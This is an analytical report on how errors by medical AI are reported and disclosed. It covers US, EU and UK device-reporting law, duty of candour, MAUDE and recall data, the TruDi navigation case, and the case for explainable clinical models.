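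Hospitals have tried to use the privilege to withhold records it does not cover. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold incident reports that state law required it to make or keep, even if it had stored them in its patient safety system.

The greater weakness is that the lessons may not spread beyond the patient safety organization that receives the reports. It may share findings once it has removed the identifying details, but the Act does not require it to publish them. There are dozens of these organizations, and hospitals that run the same version of an image reader may report to different ones. Each organization could then receive reports of two or three puzzling misses without seeing a pattern. United's warning failed to reach TWA for much the same reason.

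### Who must report a device, and by when

Medical device law imposes separate reporting duties, mostly on manufacturers. In the United States these come from Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and in the European Union from Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation. Both set reporting deadlines, and Great Britain has had similar ones since June 2025. The Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians tell the MHRA about problems with medicines and devices, is voluntary.

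| Rule | Who reports what, and to whom | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 803, manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur; to the FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection or the FDA asks | Individual reports, without patients' names or trade secrets |
| US Part 803, hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days | Individual reports that reach the FDA, without names |
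| EU Article 87 | Manufacturers report serious incidents and safety corrections to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | Safety notices, but generally not individual reports |
| Great Britain, manufacturers | Serious incidents and safety corrections; to the MHRA | Same as the EU | Safety notices, but generally not individual reports |
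| UK Yellow Card | Anyone may report a suspected problem; to the MHRA | None | No search tool for device incidents yet |

The reporting deadline generally runs from when the manufacturer or hospital learns of the event, and neither has to wait for proof. An American manufacturer has to report if its information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. In the EU, a reasonable possibility of a causal link is enough.

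These rules are hard to apply to AI. If the image reader misses a tumour, the manufacturer can argue that nothing malfunctioned, because even a working reader misses some cancers. Under Part 803, that argument does not by itself excuse the manufacturer from reporting if the delay seriously injured the patient, because the duty to report injuries covers inadequate design and user error as well as malfunctions. But someone first has to link the late diagnosis to the software and tell the manufacturer, which may take a year or more. EU law counts a deterioration in performance as an incident, so drift is reportable if it has caused serious harm or might do so, but the manufacturer has to notice it first.

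Doctors' offices have no duty to report under Part 803. Under Article 87, EU countries must encourage clinicians and patients to report, but national law determines whether reporting is mandatory. None of the rules in the table apply to products that are not legally medical devices, including many AI scribes, so the supplier in the hypothetical case may not have to report to the MHRA.

### What the EU AI Act adds

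Article 73 of the EU's AI Act adds a reporting duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. Providers must generally report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, paragraph 10 limits the duty to breaches of those fundamental rights laws, since Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation already covers injuries.

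If the image reader misses a cancer and the patient is seriously harmed, the manufacturer reports it only under Article 87. If the manufacturer finds that its product misses far more cancers in patients of one ethnic group, it may have to make a second report under the AI Act, because the disparity could be unlawful discrimination.

That second duty is still some time away. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety laws. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. It should therefore start to affect device manufacturers on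 2 August 2028, and Article 87 applies in the meantime.

### The UK's National Commission

The UK plans to make more of its device reports public. In September 2025, the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group without legal powers, to recommend a new framework. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and professor of regulatory science, chairs it, and his deputy is Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The MHRA's call for evidence was part of the commission's work. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission heard from more than 12,000 people in all.

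The Yellow Card scheme already covers AI-enabled devices, but responses to the call for evidence suggested that some healthcare professionals do not know this. The MHRA gives no figure, and the respondents volunteered, so it is impossible to tell how common the misunderstanding is. Some respondents wanted a national reporting system for AI incidents and guidance on what to report. Even with strong legal protection, clinicians may not report a strange output if they do not know whether it counts as an incident.

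The Commission's evidence also raises doubts about relying on clinicians to notice errors. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reports that participants at a meeting of eight organisations, mostly companies that work on healthcare AI, considered Yellow Card poorly suited to the technology. They proposed putting the reporting form inside the electronic patient record and having the software log its own performance. An automatic log could reveal a fall in accuracy that no single doctor would see. It would also give suppliers more data about patients, and respondents to the call for evidence worried that companies would use safety monitoring to obtain confidential records.

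The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its report on 10 September 2026, with 44 recommendations ranging from staged approval to stronger enforcement. Two directly address openness. According to Mondaq's summary, the Commission calls in recommendation 18 for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information throughout a product's life, and for greater awareness of where to report. In recommendation 37, it asks the MHRA to communicate safety concerns clearly and in a form that suits the public. The Commission also wants people to be able to look up the safety of a specific AI device, including any adverse incidents.

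The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records. *AI In Healthcare* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, says that ministers have committed to a public search tool for information on adverse incidents involving medical devices. *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists "a culture of safety and reporting" among the priorities and notes that the response does not immediately change the law. The MHRA has promised a detailed plan by spring 2027.

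A Health Bill now before Parliament would let the regulator, the MHRA, share information with British and foreign partners without a separate agreement for each one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). That could help when hospitals in several countries use the same version of a product.

### What a harmed patient learns

An injured patient needs more than a public database, and English law entitles her to an account from her healthcare provider. Under the statutory duty of candour, the provider must tell her or her representative about any unintended or unexpected incident in her care that appears to have caused death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm. NHS bodies must also disclose incidents that could still lead to such harm. The provider must speak to the patient or her representative as soon as reasonably practicable, give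 a truthful account of all the facts it knows so far, explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. It must then confirm this in writing and later send the results of its enquiries. An apology is not in itself an admission of legal liability.

The woman who took 50 mg of prednisolone needed emergency treatment, so the duty would very probably apply to her. The duty does not mention AI, but a hospital that knew its AI scribe had written the wrong dose could hardly claim to have given her all the facts if it left that out. The five patients whose doctors corrected the draft in time would not have to be told about the error.

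The United States has no general federal equivalent. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects them to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes, and some states go further. Pennsylvania requires a medical facility to disclose a serious event to the patient in writing within seven days. Most states keep some expressions of sympathy out of court, but many of these laws do not protect an admission of fault. A patient may therefore be told that her diagnosis was late but not that software read the scan.

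Hospitals often fear that candour will bring lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's health system began to disclose errors, apologise and offer compensation where it had been at fault, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010). The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not account for the whole decline, but there was no sign of the increase that hospitals feared.

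Patients may also care more about candour than about technical detail. The charity National Voices ran workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission reports that participants put accountability for harm ahead of technical explanations. The groups were small and not representative of patients.

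### Evidence for an injured patient's lawsuit

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product whose manufacturer can be liable for defects even if it was not careless. It also changes who has to produce the evidence.

If a patient in Lyon sues the manufacturer of an image reader that missed her tumour, Article 9 requires her first to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results or logs, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court may also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in a form she can understand. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from her.

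The judge has to weigh the company's trade secrets but can still order disclosure, and can restrict who sees the documents or how the parties use them in court. If the company fails to disclose what the court has ordered, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court can also presume them when the patient shows that they are likely.

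The Directive covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, so a patient injured by older software will often have to rely on the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule. The new Directive does not apply in Great Britain. It also works through individual lawsuits, and the evidence in them may never reach other hospitals because a judge can keep the documents confidential or the parties can settle.

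### Protecting the reporter and publishing the finding

The argument for confidentiality is much stronger for protecting a frightened nurse than for withholding the fault she reports. A rule could protect her name and statement while requiring someone to publish which product failed, in what conditions and with what result. NASA's aviation reporting system does roughly this, and healthcare already has two examples.

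One is the duty of American hospitals to report problems with devices. The FDA publishes their reports without patients' names, and federal law bars the parties to a private lawsuit from using a hospital's report as evidence unless the hospital knew it was false. Manufacturers' reports do not have that protection, although filing one does not count as an admission that the device caused the injury.

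The other is HSSIB, which is investigating AI scribes in English hospitals. By law it must keep what witnesses tell it confidential, with narrow exceptions, but it publishes its findings. Courts cannot use its reports to decide liability unless the High Court allows it. A rheumatologist could tell HSSIB that he had stopped reading his letters, and HSSIB could warn every hospital about this in its report without identifying him.

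The compromise disadvantages the injured patient, who would not see the doctor's admission even though it might be the best evidence that he was negligent. This loss may be smaller with AI errors than with other medical errors, because so much of the evidence is in records. The recording, the draft and the edit history show what the doctor said, what the scribe wrote and that he did not change the dose. The patient can make much of her case without his admission, provided the hospital preserves the records and a court gives her access to them. If the supplier deletes the recording after 14 days and the doctor's statement is confidential, she may have neither.

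Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small hospital. If only one clinic used a laptop microphone in March, anyone who works there can identify the doctor. The MHRA could publish national totals for each software version without naming the hospital, which would also make it easier to show the exposure denominator. Young people in the National Voices workshops supported a similar arrangement that would let the health service learn from errors without giving more people access to identifiable data.

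Suppliers have a weaker claim to protection than staff. A company with a legal duty to report does not need a promise of anonymity. If its scribe confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" on laptop microphones, that is not much of a trade secret, since any customer could discover it. Its source code and training data have a stronger claim to secrecy, but a regulator can examine them without publishing them. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes requiring companies and other organisations to report certain AI incidents promptly to an independent outside body. Combining this with protected, voluntary reports from clinicians would avoid relying solely on suppliers to be candid or on doctors to risk speaking up.

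The UK's planned search tool could put the compromise into practice. An entry would be useful to another hospital only if it gave the software version and the conditions in which the error occurred. If the tool covers only medical devices, a hospital worried about its AI scribe will find nothing there, even if another hospital has already traced the same fault to the microphone.

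## What the existing error records show

The United States already has a public search tool of the kind that Britain is planning. The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database holds reports of suspected problems with medical devices, and anyone can read them. Its reports of AI errors are few and uninformative, which suggests that publication alone is not enough to spread the lessons of those errors. Publicity may discourage people from reporting, but it is probably not the main reason for the lack of useful reports.

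### Who writes a report

MAUDE combines mandatory reports with voluntary ones from clinicians and patients. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report lists the device, its manufacturer, the dates of the event and the report, and the event type (malfunction, injury, death or other). It also has two free-text sections, one describing the event and one with the manufacturer's comments and follow-up.

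Manufacturers write most of the reports, and outsiders can rarely check their accounts. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each. Medtronic may well be right, but a hospital that owns the monitors cannot verify its conclusion from the database.

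Software also makes up a tiny part of the record. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports for all devices from 2015 to 2019, of which 215 concerned products that are purely software. Software errors can be harder to notice than a broken pump, because a missed tumour may look like an ordinary late diagnosis.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, and said it would replace the MAUDE database in May. Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026), a trade guide from June, describes the change as complete. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the system to include automatic charts and device reports going back to 1986, and warns that outsiders will more easily misread the data. Reporting duties have not changed,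 so the new system will publish the same kind of information faster.

### What researchers found in the reports

Lyell and colleagues (2023), whose results Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise, analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% (about 43) described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% (about 11) described near misses. In the hypothetical scribe case, doctors caught five of the nine wrong doses before signing. If clinicians catch a similar share of AI errors in practice, very few of those catches are reported to the FDA. This fits the argument that near-miss reporting depends on people volunteering information, although it does not show whether fear or lack of time keeps them from doing so.

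For *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices to see whether a reader could tell if AI had contributed to the event. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to AI and that another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide. The share potentially related to AI could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, depending on the unclear cases.

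Many products on the FDA's AI list are large machines with some AI inside, which makes the error records harder to interpret. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that 399 of the 1,614 entries (24.7%) are imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, in which the AI typically reduces noise, positions the patient or takes measurements. A report about a jammed scanner table would count as a report about an AI-enabled device. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the list, and only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

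The most detailed study, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), started from the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Its final dataset contains 823 devices and 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products account for 63% of the reports. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which is sold directly to consumers, had 275. The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product categories contain only 82%.

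Of the 943 reports, 857 were classified as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and the text of both reports indicated that the device was not to blame. The classifications alone would therefore overstate the number of deaths caused by devices.

Babic and colleagues also object to the label "injury" on a report involving HeartFlow, a company that analyses heart scans. A patient received a negative result, later had serious chest pain, and needed urgent cardiac catheterization when a new scan showed that the first result was wrong. HeartFlow traced the mistake to one of its analysts, not the software. The researchers consider the label inaccurate because the device did not cause the injury. That seems too strict, since the reporting rules cover user error and the patient was injured after a wrong result from the product, whoever made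 the mistake. The problem is that a single label cannot record both what happened to the patient and what caused it.

The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, the date from 32%, and the reporter's occupation from 30%. In MAUDE as a whole, the date was missing from 22% and the occupation from 13%. These gaps matter more for AI because a model's performance can depend on where and on whom a hospital uses it. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and failed. In one case, DarioHealth recorded that the customer had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

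This comparison matters to the dispute about confidentiality because reports about AI devices and other devices appear in the same public database, so publicity alone cannot explain why the AI reports are less complete. One explanation is that the person reporting often cannot see what the software did. Another is the unusual mix of products, since customers at home probably give less detail than hospitals do. But MAUDE also gives little support to the view that openness is sufficient. Its reports have been public for years, and in a third of the sample that Handley's team read, nobody could tell whether AI was involved.

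Some errors cannot appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues describe a badly calibrated device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. Even a well-calibrated device would give that figure to some healthy patients, so no single case gives a doctor reason to report the device. A doctor who finds a tool useless may also just stop looking at it, and the database would have no record of that either.

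### Why a count cannot rank two products

Suppose MAUDE contains 40 reports of cancers missed by image reader A and 10 of cancers missed by image reader B. A hospital choosing between them might prefer B.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of missed cancers | 40 | 10 |
| Scans read | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 scans | 2 | 5 |
| Share of misses that users report | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
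| Actual misses per 10,000 scans | 20 | 10 |

With the exposure denominator, the order reverses, because hospitals use A ten times as much. It reverses again if B's customers report half of the misses they experience and A's customers only a tenth. B really is the safer product in this example, but the hospital could not have known that from the 40 and the 10, or even from the rates. (The comparison also assumes that the two readers see the same proportion of patients with cancer.)

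MAUDE contains the reports in the first row but not the number of scans, and nobody knows what share of misses users report. Calculating the miss rate requires both figures. To estimate the share reported, someone has to check a sample of uses, whether or not anyone complained about them.

DarioHealth's 275 reports illustrate the problem. Some came from customers who had made mistakes, including one who had used an expired cartridge of test strips. Others may reflect the company's diligence in reporting, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but both were about reported failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered severe harm, but a patient could die if the same thing happened during a cardiac arrest.

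### What recalls add

A recall is better evidence of a fault than a report is, because the manufacturer has decided that something needs correcting. In the United States, the term also covers corrections such as a software patch, so a recalled product may stay on the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been involved in 182 recall events. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to be model failures.

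The figure that attracted attention, 43%, is the share of recall events that happened within a year of the device's clearance (79 out of 182). The share of AI devices recalled in their first year was much lower, about 3.4% by the paper's own estimate. Lee's team wrote that 43% was about double the figure for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Reuters gave the 43% correctly but then called the comparison "about twice the recall rate". Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* went further and said that AI devices had twice the baseline recall rate. The doubling is in the share of recalls that came within a year, which does not show whether AI devices were recalled more often.

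Even the doubling may partly reflect how new these devices are. Suppose each of 400 devices has a 2% chance of one recall in every year on the market. If 100 of them have been on sale for five years and 300 for only one, there will be about eight first-year recalls and eight later ones, so half are early. If all 400 had been on sale for five years, only a fifth would be early, even though the risk is the same. Lee's team acknowledges limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022, and the study it cites for comparison covered devices from 2008 to 2017.

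A second analysis found a similar frequency of recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. Both teams worked from the FDA's AI list over much the same period, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

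Both studies link recalls to weak clinical evidence. In the first, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall after adjustment for other factors. In the second, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of this gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the products. For a typical device with no earlier warning signs, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlap almost entirely.

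The type of product made a clearer difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware has more parts that can fail, and companies may also correct pure software without calling it a recall. Lee's team excluded software updates that were not labelled as recalls. There could be many of these, since 44.9% of the radiology devices in the study by Li and colleagues had changed version. A low recall rate for AI software may therefore mean that it is safe, or that companies fix its faults in routine updates that are not counted as recalls.

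Of the 43 recalled devices, only 14 had a MAUDE report that Ren's team could match to them. Another seven appeared only in safety notices from European regulators, and 22 appeared in neither source. Some manufacturers probably found the fault themselves before anyone complained, as they should. Still, a hospital that relied on MAUDE to identify faulty products would have found nothing about two-thirds of the recalled devices.

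### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. According to Reuters, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so on the market, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after the change.

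At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of an instrument. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, one following an operation in June 2022 and the other in May 2023.

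Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and rushed it to market. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the product, its AI and the injuries. It said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. A court order keeps some of the evidence from the public.

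The increase from eight reports to 100 is large even when measured per year, from fewer than three to about 25. But if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per use did not change. If they used it three times as often, reports per use tripled, which could still have several explanations. Hospitals may have become more willing to report. The FDA sometimes receives more than one report of the same incident. Acclarent may also have changed other parts of the product at the same time.

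FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records another software fault. With one software version and a particular surgical instrument, the screen showed the instrument's tip in the wrong place. The notice lists possible consequences including leaks of brain fluid and damage to the base of the skull. It gives the cause as a "software design change" and does not mention AI. The recall covers 141 units. This fault might account for some of the reported injuries or none.

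According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the displayed position of the instruments, which navigation systems had to show before they had any AI. The new software could have interfered with that display, but an investigator would have to demonstrate this from the logs.

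None of this rules out a fault in TruDi. A ninefold increase in reports is a good reason to investigate, and journalists could notice it because the database is public. An inquiry would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each operation, and whether the AI feature was on. It would then test the old and new versions on the same cases.

The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* said that the 100 reports were related to the device's AI, which Reuters had been careful not to claim. *Incident 1436* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, keeps the word "alleged" but relies only on the Reuters article. A reader who found all three accounts might think they corroborated one another.

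### Proposals for better reports

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to submit an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which customers use the device. The update would also cover performance in different groups of patients and how stable the outputs are, which manufacturers could check by comparing the results for pairs of similar patients. These updates would reveal drift and other problems that no individual report can show. But if all 1,614 products on the FDA's list filed every quarter, the agency would receive almost 6,500 updates a year. Reuters reports that one FDA unit with about 40 AI scientists lost about 15 of them in early 2025.

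A simpler idea, which Babic's team takes from the legal scholar Sara Gerke, is a label like the nutrition panel on food. It would list the patient groups on which the manufacturer had trained and tested the product, so a clinic could see that a tool tested on men in their forties might not suit its elderly patients. The label could include a warning that drift is possible, but it couldn't show whether drift had occurred.

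Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. This gives the company a strong reason to collect the data, but it could remove a useful product because a small firm could not afford the study. They also suggest closer surveillance of higher-risk products, as regulators do with medicines, which would spare most companies the extra monitoring. For example, the FDA could require detailed monitoring of software that decides which scans a radiologist sees first and leave software that sharpens an image under the ordinary rules. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already lets the agency order surveillance studies of certain devices whose failure would be likely to have serious consequences.

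If the FDA had targeted its surveillance only at devices that already had MAUDE reports, it would have missed 29 of the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study. Adding European notices, in line with that team's call for a unified system, would have reduced the number missed to 22. It would be safer to choose devices by what could happen to a patient if the software failed, because the FDA can judge that before anyone has complained.

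Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that hospitals and developers track harm and near misses per exposure and record the software version. The number of uses and the software version seem the best place to start. They would have helped with every problem in the TruDi case, and many suppliers already collect them to bill customers and distribute updates. Companies may regard sales volumes as confidential, but a regulator could publish them in bands, such as 10,000 to 50,000 uses a month. Full quarterly updates could then be limited to high-risk products. Sebin and Karaman Sebin concede that there is little evidence so far that any of these governance measures reduce harm to patients.

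### How to test whether publication prevents repeat errors

None of these studies measured whether hospitals that read about an error went on to avoid it. The FDA's move from quarterly to real-time publication is a poor natural experiment because it applied to every device at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Easier access may also encourage people to report, so reports could rise even if errors fell.

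A regulator could run a better test with minor faults. Whenever a manufacturer confirmed one, it would immediately notify all its customers privately. The regulator would then choose at random whether to publish the finding that week or three months later. The test would exclude serious faults, because delaying a public warning about them would be unethical.

For each fault, researchers would need an identifier used by every hospital, the software version at each site, the monthly number of uses, and the dates on which the site received the warning and installed the correction. They would also need to audit a sample of uses to count repeat errors, rather than wait for reports. For an AI scribe, a program could compare the doses in letters with those in the recordings and send mismatches to a pharmacist.

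If the same error recurred twice in every 10,000 uses without publication, and publication halved that rate, the test would need about 250,000 audited uses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the errors clustered in a few hospitals. Researchers should also include hospitals that use a different product built on the same underlying model. Like the owners of the Therac-20, those hospitals would not receive the manufacturer's private notice, so they have the most to gain from a public one.

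## The case for requiring explanations

Investigators study an error after it has reached a patient or come close. If a clinician could see why the software gave its output, she might catch the error before acting on it, and the patient could object before treatment began. Supporters of mandatory explanations also argue that a doctor, who has to answer for what she does to a patient, cannot do so if she relies on a number that nobody can explain.

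### A doctor who has to justify her decision

Suppose a risk score gives a man recovering from bowel surgery a 30% chance of deteriorating within a day. The ward's alert threshold is 25%, so the doctor on call receives an alert. She could move him to intensive care, order a scan, or wait and examine him again. Whatever she chooses, the man and her consultant may ask her why.

In *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) argue that clinicians have an ethical duty to justify their decisions in terms that other people can understand. Specialists already work this way. When a surgeon recommends an operation, her colleagues can question her reasoning and the patient can ask what she is worried about. If an AI system gives only a figure such as "30%", they have no reasoning to question.

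A good test record is of limited help with one patient. In the screening example, the clinic could not tell the 9 correct alerts from the 99 false ones. An explanation might help separate them, for instance by showing that one alert came from a patch of the image that the radiologist recognises as an old scar.

In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) compare using AI to arguing with a colleague. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while the model recommends another. She finds that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. If the link had been spurious, she could have kept to her own plan. With an opaque model, she could only have chosen between the two treatments without knowing why the model disagreed. They quote Kempt and Nagel, who write that such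 a disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

Lim and colleagues accept that a doctor who simply obeyed the model would have given the same, better treatment, but point out that she would have learned nothing she could use for her next patient. They cite a model of survival after cardiac arrest that gave unexpected weight to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding which patients should receive a form of heart-lung support. Quinn and colleagues worry that clinicians who depend on unexplained outputs will gradually lose their own skills.

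Lim and colleagues think a hospital has a reason to prefer a model its doctors can question, but that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh this reason. Their argument applies fully only to explanations that closely match how the model works, which they concede may not exist for the most powerful models.

The doctor on the surgical ward has at least four questions about the alert.

| Clinician's question | A useful answer for this patient |
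|---|---|
| Why this patient? | His fast pulse and raised lactate explain most of the difference from the ward's usual risk |
| How certain is the estimate? | Of past patients with scores near 30%, between 26% and 33% deteriorated; one of his blood results is missing |
| What would change it? | With a normal pulse, the estimate would be 14%, which is below the threshold |
| Does the system suit him? | The developer tested it on surgical patients, but on few who take beta blockers, which slow the pulse |

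Lactate is a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If the doctor knows that the man had just walked back from physiotherapy when the nurse took his pulse, she can check his pulse again in twenty minutes. The model did not have that information, and without a reason for the alert, the doctor would not know that the walk mattered.

The answers to two of the doctor's four questions, those about certainty and suitability, come from the developer's tests and training data. A hospital could therefore have these answers even for a model that nobody can explain, so rules that require only openness about a product can still help.

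### What the patient needs to know

The man in the bed may want to know whether anyone used AI in his care, what for, who made the decision, and what else they could do for him. He is unlikely to ask about lactate. Because patients and clinicians need different information, *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) treats them as separate audiences. It links what patients should learn to informed consent law, and what clinicians should learn to the rules on medical devices.

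A UK government summary of the National Commission's evidence supports this separation. People in the National Voices workshops wanted to know when AI was in use and what part it played in their care, to be able to speak to a person, and to opt out where necessary. Young people were concerned about AI that nobody had told them about, and people with learning disabilities asked for plain language and a simple way to consent. A hospital can provide all of this without explaining how the model works internally, which may be why the groups cared less about technical explanations than about accountability.

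Consent can require more than a notice that AI was involved. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends the chemotherapy most likely to prolong the life of a patient who would prefer fewer months with milder side effects. She needs to know that the developers trained the model to predict survival, so that she and her doctor can discuss whether survival is what she wants most. A list of the blood results that influenced the recommendation would not help with that discussion.

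A patient who wants to contest a decision needs another kind of information, namely which facts the decision was based on. Suppose triage software in an emergency department gives a woman low priority because her record wrongly states that she has no chest pain. She could correct the record in a few seconds, but only if someone tells her what it says. This seems to be the strongest reason for explaining individual outputs to patients, since she may be the only person there who can see the mistake.

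The ordinary law of consent already requires doctors to explain some things to patients. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of reasonable alternatives. The case did not involve AI, and it does not clearly oblige doctors to mention software they consulted. Some American states explicitly require disclosure of AI use. California requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed professional has reviewed them, and Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis. Neither rule entitles patients to the reasons for an AI system's output.

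### Models a person can follow

The most direct way to explain an output is to use a model simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation. Hospitals use one called 2HELPS2B to estimate a patient's risk of seizures from a recording of brain activity and the patient's history. It gives one point for each of five features and two points for a sixth. A total of zero means a risk of about 5%, and a total of three means about 50%. A doctor can redo the sum by hand and see at once if someone has entered a feature wrongly.

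The best-known argument for such models comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models on patients' records to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

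Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there was so effective that these patients died less often than other people with pneumonia. A model that had learned this pattern would have classed them as low-risk and suggested treating them at home, without the care that was keeping them alive. The neural network had been trained on the same data and might well have learned the same pattern, but nobody could check. The team judged the network too risky to use and chose a simpler, less accurate model.

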